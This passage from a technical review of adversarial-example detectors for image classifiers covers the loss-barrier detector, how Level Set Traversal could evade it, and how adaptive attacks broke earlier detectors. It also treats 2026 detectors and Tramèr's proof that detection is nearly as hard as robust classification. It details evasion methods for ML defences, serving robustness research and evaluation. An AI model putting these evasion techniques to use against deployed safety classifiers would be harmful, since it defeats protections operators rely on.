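3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ − (Δ · g / ‖g‖²) · g. A small move in this direction leaves the loss approximately unchanged.
4. Move the image by 1% of that vector.
5. Add a correction of at most 0.002 per pixel value that lowers the loss for "goose". This makes up for confidence lost because the level set curves.
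6. Stop if the probability of "goose" has fallen more than 0.2 below its starting value. Otherwise repeat, up to 400 times in total.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with Δ = (0.6, 0.2) and g = (1, −1). The part of Δ along g is (0.2, −0.2), so step 3 leaves (0.4, 0.4). Step 4 then adds (0.004, 0.004) to the image.

This restriction excludes one direction, which is half of the available dimensions with two pixels but only one of 150,528 in an ImageNet image. Without the restriction, each iteration would remove 1% of the remaining difference from the destination picture, leaving 37% after 100 iterations and 1.8% after 400. The measured difference shrank at close to this rate, with a root mean square of 0.141 after 100 iterations, 0.052 after 200, 0.019 after 300 and 0.008 after 400. Keeping the network confident in "goose" therefore hardly slowed the approach to the terrier.

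The final image looks like the terrier, but the network labels it a goose. The algorithm checks confidence only along its own winding route, yet the straight path from the goose to the final image also has high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues link this to how they smooth the corrections over successive iterations in the fifth step.

The tests used about 1,000 starting images from ImageNet, with five destination images each, and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, with nine each. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation of the distance in brackets. Path confidence is the average probability of the starting class along the straight path.

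| Network | Confidence in starting image | Maximum-norm distance from destination picture | Path confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.99 | 0.046 (0.020) | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.746 (0.124) | 0.93 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.85 | 0.116 (0.030) | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.821 (0.117) | 0.73 |
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10, normal | 0.99 | 0.071 (0.033) | 0.985 |

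DeiT-S is a small vision transformer. For the normal ResNet-50, the average distance of 0.046 is about one and a half times the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031. The standard deviation is large enough that some images were probably within the budget, but Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report how many. Using steps of 5% instead of 1%, on a smaller set of 500 images, they reduced the average distance to 0.040 and raised the path confidence to 0.985.

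The adversarially trained networks gave much larger distances, with at least one pixel value typically changing by three quarters of its full range or more. Three adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 gave similar results, with distances of 0.60 to 0.65. Most pixels changed far less, and the ResNet-50 images still closely resembled their destination pictures, but the largest changes were well outside any common maximum-norm budget. Adversarial training may therefore make the barrier considerably harder to remove within such a budget.

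These distances do not set a lower limit on the perturbation budget an attacker needs. The algorithm has no such budget and moves towards the destination picture until it stops, and it never optimises the straight path directly. An attack that worked within a budget and optimised that path might find closer images.

### Using the algorithm against the detector

To evade the loss-barrier detector, an attacker would use the template as the starting image and the photograph to be disguised as the destination image. The result would look like the photograph, but the network would give it the template's class, and the loss along the straight path between the result and the template would mostly be low. This takes little computation. A batch of 100 ImageNet images took 102 seconds on one GPU, about four times as long as 100 steps of PGD.

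Vrabel and colleagues call these images pathological samples that lie outside the network's normal data. That may be true, but an attacker can still submit them, so the detector has to recognise them.

Whether the attack would work in practice depends on several untested factors. One is the network, because the detector's results come from VGG-16, while Balasubramanian and colleagues used a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. The attack's average distance of 0.071 is also more than twice the common budget, and its average root-mean-square difference of 0.020 corresponds to a Euclidean length of 1.1, about twice the usual limit of 128/255.

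An attacker could clip the image to the budget and then continue with PGD on the loss curve. For the normal ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference is 0.008, so at most about 6.5% of pixel values can differ by more than 8/255, and clipping would change few of them. For CIFAR-10, the limit is about 41%, so clipping could disrupt the attack much more. Nobody has measured how much of the barrier would return after clipping.

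Average confidence can also be high when the loss has a narrow peak. If 24 of 25 points on a path have a probability of 1 and the other has a probability near 0, the average is 0.96, but the barrier is very high. On CIFAR-10, Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled ten points per path and found an overall average of 0.985. A single point near 0 would lower a path's average by 0.1, so at most roughly 15% of paths can contain such a point. Peaks could still exist between the sampled points. For the normal ResNet-50, the median confidence was close to 1 at every position along the path, so deep drops at any one position were not typical.

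The sorted logits might also reveal the attack. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an image can have a normal loss but unusual logits. Level Set Traversal doesn't control for this. However, Vrabel and colleagues found that the logits improve detection only slightly, and an attacker could add them to the objective.

Finally, the curve could be suspiciously flat. The class's probability falls to about 17% at the peak of the median barrier between two natural ImageNet images, so a path with an average confidence of 0.96 is flatter than many natural ones. The current detector would probably accept it, because its stored attacks all come from methods that ignore the barrier. The owner could store examples from Level Set Traversal too, but the attacker could then aim for an ordinary natural curve instead of a flat one. That may be easier, since it leaves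 part of the barrier in place. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) describes the general problem that an attacker with enough gradient queries can make adversarial examples appear more benign than natural images.

### Possible repairs

If the templates were secret, the attacker could not compute the exact loss curve. The attacker could still collect photographs of the target class and optimise against many of them at once, so that the result might also work for the hidden template. The attack on Mixup Inference succeeded with newly drawn images, which suggests that this can work. However, those images came from a pool the attackers knew, and the defence averaged its output over many of them. Secrecy also gives no protection against a white-box attacker, who knows the template.

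The detector could instead draw a random template for every input. An attacker would then average the gradient over many possible templates at each step. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against ME-Net, a defence that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. Against one network, PGD with a single random draw per step reduced accuracy to 35%, and averaging over 40 draws reduced it to 15%. Randomness also lets an attacker retry the same image. If an image passes 20% of the time, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 89%.

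Comparing each suspect input with several fixed templates seems more promising, because one perturbation would have to lower the barrier on every path. The attacker can minimize the sum of the losses from all the paths, but the perturbation is still subject to the same size limit. However, the owner might get more false positives, since natural pairs sometimes have high barriers too.

The closest measurements are from Balasubramanian and colleagues, who took one starting image and two of the final images produced from it, and measured confidence in the starting class at 66 evenly spaced blends of the three. For the normal ResNet-50, the average was 0.56. If the blends form a regular grid with eleven points per side, 21 of them lie on the two straight paths from the starting image. Given the path confidence of 0.96, the other 45 would average about 0.37. Confidence therefore seems to be high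 mainly on or near the straight paths, so an image fitted to one template might fail with another.

This evidence is weak because each triangle joins one template to two attacked images. A test of multiple templates would need paths from several templates to the same attacked image. The low confidence inside the triangles may come from mixing two attacked images, which weakens both perturbations. Average confidence inside the triangles also varied between networks, from 0.68 for the normal DeiT-S to 0.83 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.86 for the normal WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Several templates might therefore help less on CIFAR-10, where the detector performs best.

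A curved path would change the attacker's calculation very little. Suppose the detector bends the path towards a second natural image c:

B(α) = (1 − α)² · a + 2α(1 − α) · c + α² · x

On the curve, the suspect's weight is α², so at α = 0.5 the attacker can change the blend by only ε/4. The straight path has the same limit at α = 0.25, because the attacker's influence on any blend depends only on the suspect's weight. The gradient also remains easy to compute. The curve's main benefit is that it adds another natural image, much as a second template would.

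The detector could also search for a low-loss path and count its bends, since the path to the altered revolver needed more bends than paths between natural images usually do. The search would be slow but harder to attack with gradients, because each change to the suspect image changes the outcome of the search. Vrabel and colleagues did not measure how reliably the number of bends separates natural images from adversarial ones, even for oblivious attacks.

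A detector could also continue the straight path slightly beyond the suspect. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that confidence drops rapidly just past the final image of Level Set Traversal, so checking the loss at α = 1.05, for instance, would probably catch an unmodified version of the algorithm. The detector's designer would first need to test how natural images behave at the same point. An adaptive attacker could add this point to the objective, and would have slightly more influence there than at the suspect because the perturbation is 5% larger.

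## What happened to other detectors that probe the surroundings of an input?

No one has published an adaptive attack on the loss-barrier detector, so the best guide to its prospects is the record of similar detectors, which is poor. Researchers have proposed many signals that separate natural images from attacked ones, but attackers who optimised against those signals have usually removed them. The detectors differ mainly in how much more attackers had to change the image to evade detection.

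Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network, three used principal component analysis, and the other four used statistical tests, randomness or blurring. In the white-box setting, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much less effective than their designers believed even when the attacker was unaware of the detector but used a strong attack.

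Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so they judged each detector mainly by the average Euclidean distance between the original image and the adversarial one. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, that distance was 2.05 for an unprotected network.

One of the ten signals came from a quirk of MNIST. Principal component analysis describes an image as a combination of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial images contain unusually large amounts of the last patterns, along which natural images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the pixels near the border, which are almost always zero in natural MNIST images because the digits sit in the middle of the frame. Ordinary attacks change these pixels along with the rest, but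 an attacker could avoid detection by leaving them unchanged. On CIFAR-10, natural and adversarial images did not detectably differ in their amounts of the last patterns.

### Kernel density and dropout

Feinman and colleagues (2017) proposed a detector based on kernel density, which measures how close an image lies to the training images of its predicted class. It compares them in the network's last hidden layer:

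KDE(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

Here h(x) is the layer's output for the image, the sum runs over the n training images s of the predicted class, and σ sets how quickly a training image's term shrinks with distance. (The formula in Carlini and Wagner's paper lacks the minus sign, without which distant images would count most.) With σ² = 4 and three training images at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the terms are 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, and the density is their average, 0.39. The detector flags images with a low density.

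Carlini and Wagner say this is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the network's features. The loss-barrier detector also ends with a nearest-neighbour comparison, but of loss curves.

The density detector caught oblivious Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. To evade it on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial image and then continued the optimisation with an extra term:

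max(−log KDE(x′) − m, 0)

They set m to the median of −log KDE over the training images. The term therefore falls to zero once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images, and the attack stops increasing the density. The average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. The attack worked equally well when the attacker had only 5% of the training data and the detector used the other 95%. If the same holds for loss curves, an attacker would not need the exact vectors that the loss-barrier detector stores.

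Feinman and colleagues also proposed a detector based on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. The idea is that a natural image keeps its label whichever neurons are off, while an adversarial image may not. The detector runs the network L times and computes

U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖Fᵢ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ Fᵢ(x)‖²

where Fᵢ(x) is the list of class probabilities in run i. If two runs give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), U is 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. If they give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is 0.32. With 30 runs, the detector caught 75% of oblivious Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

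Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector by treating "adversarial" as an extra class whose score depended on U, and running their usual attack on the combined function. The detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that the problem was the attack's objective. U depends on probabilities, which can vary by orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance the objective's terms.

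They then fixed several versions of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and added up their losses for the target class. An image that fools all of these versions will probably fool new random ones too, which keeps U small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector was the same in both attempts, so the earlier 60% was due to a weakness in the attack.

The border pixels and the dropout test show different ways to overestimate a detector. The border pixels did differ between natural and attacked images, but the difference depended on the dataset and on attacks that weren't designed to avoid it. In the dropout test, the attacker tried to remove the difference but failed because the objective was badly chosen. A designer who has run an adaptive attack has dealt with the first problem, but may still overestimate the detector if the attack used a poor objective.

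### Shifts in the logits under noise

Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020 resemble the loss barrier in that they move an input and measure how the network's output changes.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to an image and measure how far the predicted class's lead over each rival falls. The lead is the difference between their logits. For a predicted class y and a rival i, the fall is

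[z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)] − average of [z_y(x + noise) − zᵢ(x + noise)]

The detector flags the image if this exceeds a threshold for any rival. The following numbers are invented, with a threshold of 2:

| Image | Lead before noise | Average lead after noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| PGD made to withstand noise | 40 | 35 | 5 |
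| Adversarial, with a natural lead | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Carlini-Wagner images lie so close to the decision boundary that noise often moves them back across it. In PGD images, the predicted class has an unnaturally large lead over the other classes, so noise can reduce that lead by more.

In their own adaptive test, Roth and colleagues ran PGD with the gradient at each step averaged over many noisy copies of the image. Averaging makes the wrong label more stable, but PGD still raises the network's confidence in that label as far as it can. In most of the resulting images, the wrong label's lead was too large, so the detector caught them. They reported a detection rate of 71.4% for a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255.

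Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective to matching the logits of a natural image from another class, and used PGD to minimise the squared difference between the two images' logits. The classifier then gave the wrong label with ordinary confidence. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When they also averaged the matching objective over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate. Hosseini and colleagues independently published a very similar attack in 2019.

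The same attack could remove some of the evidence available to the loss-barrier detector. Matching a natural image's logits would make the suspect's sorted logits, and its loss at the end of the curve, look like those of a natural image. It would not directly change the middle of the curve, where the attacker would still need to lower the loss at the blends. Tramèr and colleagues also expect logit matching to work poorly on adversarially trained classifiers, whose logits are harder to move towards those of another class.

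### Noise stability and the effort needed to change the label

Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, subtitled *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, relied on two properties of natural images. Slight noise barely changes the network's output for them, yet an attack needs only a few steps to change their label. The detector flags an image if either condition holds:

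Σᵢ |fᵢ(x + noise) − fᵢ(x)| > τ₁  or  number of attack steps > τ₂

Here fᵢ is the probability of class i, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds. An adversarial image just across a boundary should fail the noise test, and one deep inside the wrong class should need too many steps. An earlier defence used only noise, and attackers evaded it with high-confidence images, which the step count would have detected.

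Hu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack whose loss had four terms: one rewarded misclassification, one rewarded stability under noise, and two rewarded closeness to a boundary. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could satisfy all four at once, and suspected that the misclassification term outweighed the others.

Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that, in Hu and colleagues' original tests, PGD with a budget of 0.1 succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy but over 32% of the time with the difference between logits. The choice of loss usually changes the success rate by only a few percentage points. The gap arose because the code for maximum-norm PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. When a network is very confident, the cross-entropy gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller, so each step hardly changes the image. The detector also used this code to count its own attack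 steps. Hu and colleagues told Tramèr's team that they had left out the sign on purpose, but Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version would probably have made the detector stronger.

Their attack didn't need the four-part loss. It ran 100 steps of standard PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial image x′, and then searched the straight path back to the original image x:

x(α) = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

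If a blend was stable under noise but too far from a boundary, the search moved towards the boundary. If it was close to a boundary but unstable, the search moved away from it. If it failed both tests, the attack started again with a new x′. Every blend stays within the perturbation budget because it contains only a fraction of the change in x′.

The path usually contained an image that passed both tests. Under the original paper's limits on the attacker, accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images. The two properties Hu and colleagues had found in natural images were therefore easy to reproduce in adversarial ones. Earlier attacks had not produced such images because PGD goes far past the decision boundary and Carlini-Wagner stops right next to it.

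### Blending with other images

Mixup Inference, which blends the input with natural images, looked strong mainly because Pang and colleagues tested it with a weak adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues had two reasons to distrust that test before they ran their own. First, against an adversarially trained network, the adaptive attack did hardly any better than the oblivious one, although knowing the defence should normally help an attacker a great deal. Second, Pang and colleagues described the attack inconsistently. Their main text described averaging several finished perturbations, which is what the code did, while their appendix described a single PGD run that averaged gradients over several blends.

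Averaging the perturbations from separate PGD runs can cancel out their changes. If one run raises a pixel by 8/255 and another lowers it by 8/255, the average leaves the pixel unchanged. Averaging the gradients at each step instead gives the attack one direction that works reasonably well across the blends, and later steps can build on it.

### Detectors published in 2026

The detector in *GeoDetect* works with vision-language models, which turn images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that matching images and captions are close together. It scores an image by, for example, the average distance from its embedding to the ten nearest embeddings of natural images, or by local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, attacks push embeddings away from those of natural images.

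The weighted-sum test used a fixed weight of 0.1 on the detector's score. The table gives AUC in percent on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. "Image" attacks target the image embedding, and "joint" attacks target an embedding that combines image and text.

| Model | Attack | Neighbour distance, oblivious | Neighbour distance, adaptive | LID, oblivious | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
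| CLIP (ResNet-50) | Image | 99.99 | 67.82 | 98.45 | 83.81 |
| CLIP (transformer) | Image | 100 | 61.16 | 99.37 | 31.56 |
| ALBEF | Image | 99.75 | 51.38 | 94.99 | 71.78 |
| ALBEF | Joint | 54.84 | 49.82 | 74.26 | 89.83 |
| TCL | Joint | 32.89 | 50.57 | 84.72 | 91.83 |

The paper describes the detector as robust in this test and against selective-gradient attacks, which is generous given the Flickr30k results. On that collection, neighbour distance falls to about chance for ALBEF and TCL, and LID does worse than chance on one version of CLIP. Results are better on a second collection, COCO, with adaptive AUCs of 68% to 74% for neighbour distance and 84% to 95% for LID.

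The joint attacks show problems of both kinds. Against TCL, neighbour distance had an AUC of 32.89% even when the attacker ignored the detector, so the attacked images tended to lie closer to natural images than other natural images did. The theorem's assumptions evidently don't hold for that attack. LID detected the adaptive attack more easily than the oblivious one. An attacker who knows the detector can always use the oblivious attack instead, so this result suggests that the adaptive attack was poor. Part of the difference may come from the smaller reference batches in the adaptive tests of ALBEF and TCL.

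Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test a batch of inputs at once. They compare the batch with a set of natural images and raise an alarm if the two differ too much in either of two measurements:

- The spread of the features in the network's second-to-last layer. With their similarity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, this is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images.
- The response to noise. The detector adds slight random noise to each image 200 times and records how the features vary together.

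To set the threshold, they pool the two sets and shuffle them into new groups 100 times, repeating the measurements each time. They raise an alarm only if the original difference is larger than 95% of the differences from the shuffled groups, which limits false alarms to about 5% of natural batches.

For the adaptive test, PGD tried to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier and reduce the measured difference at the same time, with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of adversarial batches that raised an alarm:

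| Measurement | 10 images, oblivious | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, oblivious | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the response to noise is harder for attackers to hide than the spread is, and that larger batches restore detection. However, their iterative attacks took only five steps, while Tramèr's team used 50 against Mixup Inference and 100 against several other defences.

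The combined detector did worse against a longer attack in their appendix, catching only 44.8% of batches of 50 after 200 steps of an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack. The average change to an image had a Euclidean length of 0.072, about a seventh of the common budget of 128/255, so the attacker may have had considerable room to do better. The same attack reduced the detection rate of a recent single-image detector to 0%, which supports the claim that batches help, though they help less than the five-step results suggest.

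An attacker can also evade a batch detector by sending very few adversarial images. When one image in a batch of 50 was adversarial, the alarm rate was 5.0%, equal to the permitted false alarm rate, even though the attack was oblivious. With 100 adversarial images among 1,000, the alarm rate was 96.1%. Zhou and colleagues estimate that halving the share of adversarial images requires about four times as many samples for the same reliability. They present the method as a way to monitor incoming traffic alongside detectors of single images.

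The third approach, in *Learning to Verify*, trains a second network, the verifier, on adaptive attacks. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attacker repeatedly searches for images that fool the classifier, stop the verifier from predicting the true label, and cause internal activity typical of the target class. The verifier learns to assign these images their true labels. At test time, the detector's score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for the classifier's predicted class.

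At a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of about 5%, 57% of successful targeted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the detector. Each of four simpler detectors let through at least 98% of the attacks designed against it. When Carlini-Wagner attacks were limited to a Euclidean distance of 3.0, about six times the common budget, 96% got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 but 38% did on STL-10, which contains larger photographs.

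The improvement came from training on attacks. When the designers removed this adversarial training, the verifier's AUC against PGD fell from 81.7% to 1.0%. In a separate comparison over three training runs, removing the patterns of internal activity raised the AUC slightly, from 79.1% to 83.2%. Those patterns mainly improved accuracy on natural images. The detector's resistance therefore doesn't depend on a fixed difference between natural and adversarial activity.

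The verifier performed almost identically against three maximum-norm attacks, two of which its designers had not used in training. This makes it less likely that the attacks simply failed to converge, but all three attacks follow gradients of similar objectives and could fail for the same reason. The adaptive results for all three 2026 detectors also come from the teams that built them. Roth, Hu and Pang and their colleagues had tested their own defences too, and other researchers then found much stronger attacks.

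### What does evasion cost the attacker?

Defenders can reply that a detector is useful if it forces attackers to change images more, even if they eventually succeed. The results from Carlini and Wagner partly support this. The table gives the average Euclidean distance that a white-box attack needed:

| Detector | Dataset | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
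| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Second network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Detectors that used another neural network barely increased the distortion an attack needed. Dropout increased it about fivefold on CIFAR-10, to an L2 distance of 1.1, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. People still couldn't see the changes, but 1.1 is more than twice the now common budget of 128/255, so an evaluation with that budget might have counted many of these attacks as failures. Whether dropout worked therefore depends on whether attacks are limited to a fixed distance or to changes people don't notice.

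The distances are also only upper bounds, because a better attack may find a closer image. In speech recognition, one detector that had looked strong compared the transcript of a whole recording with the transcript of its beginning. The designers' own adaptive attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much noise it could add. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign of an error, since enough noise should eventually produce any result. Their version of the attack always succeeded, and evading the detector raised the median change only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

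Another reply is that evasion takes more computation. Attacks on dropout must fool several versions of the network at once, and the attack on Hu and colleagues' detector at first took several minutes per image, though replacing a search over 1,000 blends with a binary search made it much faster. Detection also takes more computation, and the defender must check every input, while an attacker may need only one successful image. With ten kinds of noise, the detector in *The Odds are Odd* runs the network thousands of times per image.

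Defenders can also point out that breaking one version of a defence doesn't refute the whole idea. Tramèr and colleagues agree that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness, provided that a strong adaptive test supports the claim. They contacted the thirteen teams before publication. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Some of the defences kept part of their benefit. The better version of the defence with a separate detector for each class still had 37% accuracy, down from 55%.

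The extra distortion needed to evade a loss barrier detector is unknown. As a rough guide, the CIFAR-10 images from Level Set Traversal were about as far from their destination images as the images that evaded the dropout detector were from their originals.

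## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to every attack within distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust to every attack within distance ε/2, though the classifier may take impossibly long to run. For this kind of robustness, detection therefore has a smaller advantage over classification than it seems to, even though a detector doesn't have to identify the correct class.

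### The proof

Let F be the whole system, classifier and detector together, so that F(x) is either a class or "reject". F is robust for a natural image x of class y if two conditions hold:

- F(x) = y, so F accepts the natural image and labels it correctly.
- For every image x̂ within distance ε of x, F(x̂) is either y or "reject".

The share of natural images for which both hold is the robust accuracy with detection. The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything.

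The new classifier C must label every image. It first runs F on the image and copies F's label if F accepts. If F rejects the image, C searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that F accepts, and returns F's label for that image. If there is none, C guesses.

Suppose F is robust for x, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. C then returns the right label, for these reasons:

1. If F accepts x̂, its label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
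2. If F rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty. The original image x is within ε/2 of x̂, and F accepts it.
3. The search may find some other accepted image x′ first. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, so at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. F is robust at that distance and accepts x′, so its label for x′ is also y.

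Suppose the budget is 8/255 and a pixel's original value is 120 on the 0 to 255 scale. F gives the right label or rejects as long as the pixel stays between 112 and 128. An attacker with half the budget moves the pixel to 124, and F rejects the image. C then searches from 120 to 128, a range that includes the original value and stays within 8 of it. If the attacker had moved the pixel to 126, C would have searched from 122 to 130, missing the original value and including 129 and 130, where F might accept a wrong label. Under the maximum norm, the same reasoning applies to all pixels at once.

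Natural images that F rejects or misclassifies already count as failures of F, so the proof doesn't cover them. Suppose that out of 100 natural images, F misclassifies five, wrongly rejects another five, and correctly classifies ten more that each have an undetected adversarial example within 8/255. F's robust accuracy with detection is then 80%, so C's robust accuracy is at least 80% at 4/255. On unaltered images, C is right at least 90% of the time because it copies F whenever F accepts.

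Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped digit, by choosing the nearer codeword.

### What the theorem leaves open

For a CIFAR-10 image with whole-number pixel values, C may have to search up to 9³⁰⁷² (about 10²⁹³¹) images within a distance of 4/255. It can stop at the first one the detector accepts, and gradient descent on the detector's score might sometimes find one quickly, but this isn't guaranteed. An efficient robust detector could therefore exist even if no efficient robust classifier does.

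The theorem also assumes that F is robust to every image within the budget, including images no attacker could find in practice. A detector with failures that are infeasible for an attacker to find would not meet this condition, and C's exhaustive search might find those failures.

The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The size of an adversarial patch, a small block of altered pixels, violates it because two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single small patch could make.

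Tramèr nevertheless doubts that a lack of computation is what limits robust classifiers. C uses an already trained detector, so it needs no additional data, and it uses extra computation only when it classifies an image. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the difficulty is extending that to new images. For one artificial task, robust classification provably requires more data, however much computation is available. Other artificial tasks do require unlimited computation, but Tramèr considers them a poor guide to photographs, which people recognise reliably without it. These arguments are reasons to doubt a strong detection claim, but they don't prove it false.

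Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved that detection is equivalent to mitigation, an easier goal than classification, and this equivalence does preserve running time. A mitigating defence may either replace the network's answer with a better one or flag the input. It can be turned into a detector by flagging the input whenever its answer differs from the network's. Because mitigation allows flagging, the equivalence does not yield an efficient classifier that always answers. Their model also lets the attacker change the input by any amount.

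Comparing answers works only because a classification task has one right answer. When a system generates text, two good answers can differ, so disagreement doesn't indicate an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, attacks can be mitigated but not detected.

### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier C robust at ε/2 yields a system F robust with detection at ε. F gives an image the label C gives it, but rejects the image if C labels any image within ε/2 differently.

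Suppose C gives the label y to every image within ε/2 of a natural image x. Then F accepts x. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the midpoint between x and the altered image x̂ is within ε/2 of both. C labels the midpoint y, so if C gives x̂ any other label, F finds the disagreement and rejects x̂. Tramèr states the result for any distance measure, but this step needs a midpoint, which exists under the maximum and Euclidean norms.

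F rejects every natural image that lies within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on natural images falls to C's robust accuracy. The first construction does not reduce accuracy on natural images.

Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

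Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, dispute the assumption that rejecting altered images has no downside. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to intervene, even though the car could have read the sign. On MNIST, with alterations of up to 0.4, one published detector they tested had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% and rejected only 1.8% of natural images. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected some alteration no larger than 0.02.

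Their own theorem, for two classes, shows how such costs reduce the advantage of detection. The system rejects every image within δε of the classifier's decision boundary, where δ is a fraction its designer chooses. If rejecting a change of up to αε counts as an error, the system's error rate at budget ε is at most the classifier's error rate at the larger of

(α + δ)ε  and  (1 − δ)ε

With ε = 8/255, if rejecting a perturbed input never counts as an error (α = 0), the best choice is δ = 1/2, and the classifier has to be robust only at 4/255, as in Tramèr's converse. If rejecting inputs perturbed by up to 2/255 counts as an error, the best choice is δ = 3/8, and the classifier has to be robust at 5/255. If every rejection within the budget counts as an error, the classifier has to be robust at the full 8/255, and the option to reject brings no benefit.

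### Checking published detectors

The theorem gives a quick test of a detection claim. A reader can calculate the robust accuracy with detection that the claim implies at ε and compare it with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2. If the detector's figure is much higher, either its designers have also made a breakthrough in robust classification or the claim is wrong.

Few detection papers report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated it from the error rates:

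robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + classifier's error rate)

On CIFAR-10, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false negative rate (the share of attacks it missed) of at most 19% against adaptive attacks, at a false positive rate of at most 20%. The classifier's error rate was 5%. Subtracting all three rates from 100% gives an implied robust accuracy of at least 56%. This estimate is cautious because it counts an image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also wrongly flags it. An AUC alone doesn't give a useful bound.

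In the 2021 version of the paper, Tramèr examined thirteen detectors and found that eleven implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. The 2022 conference version added the detector by Raghuram and colleagues, which raised the count to twelve of fourteen. The table gives some of the results, including four for detectors from earlier sections and one for a detector by Miller and colleagues.

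| Detector | Dataset | Detection budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2, Euclidean | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7, Euclidean | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9, Euclidean | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0, Euclidean | at least 56% | 10% |
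| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255, maximum | at least 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, maximum | at least 66% | 79% |

Raghuram and colleagues also reported results on MNIST with a Euclidean budget of 8.9. That is well above the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another. No detector could be robust at that budget, so the reported figures must come from a weak attack.

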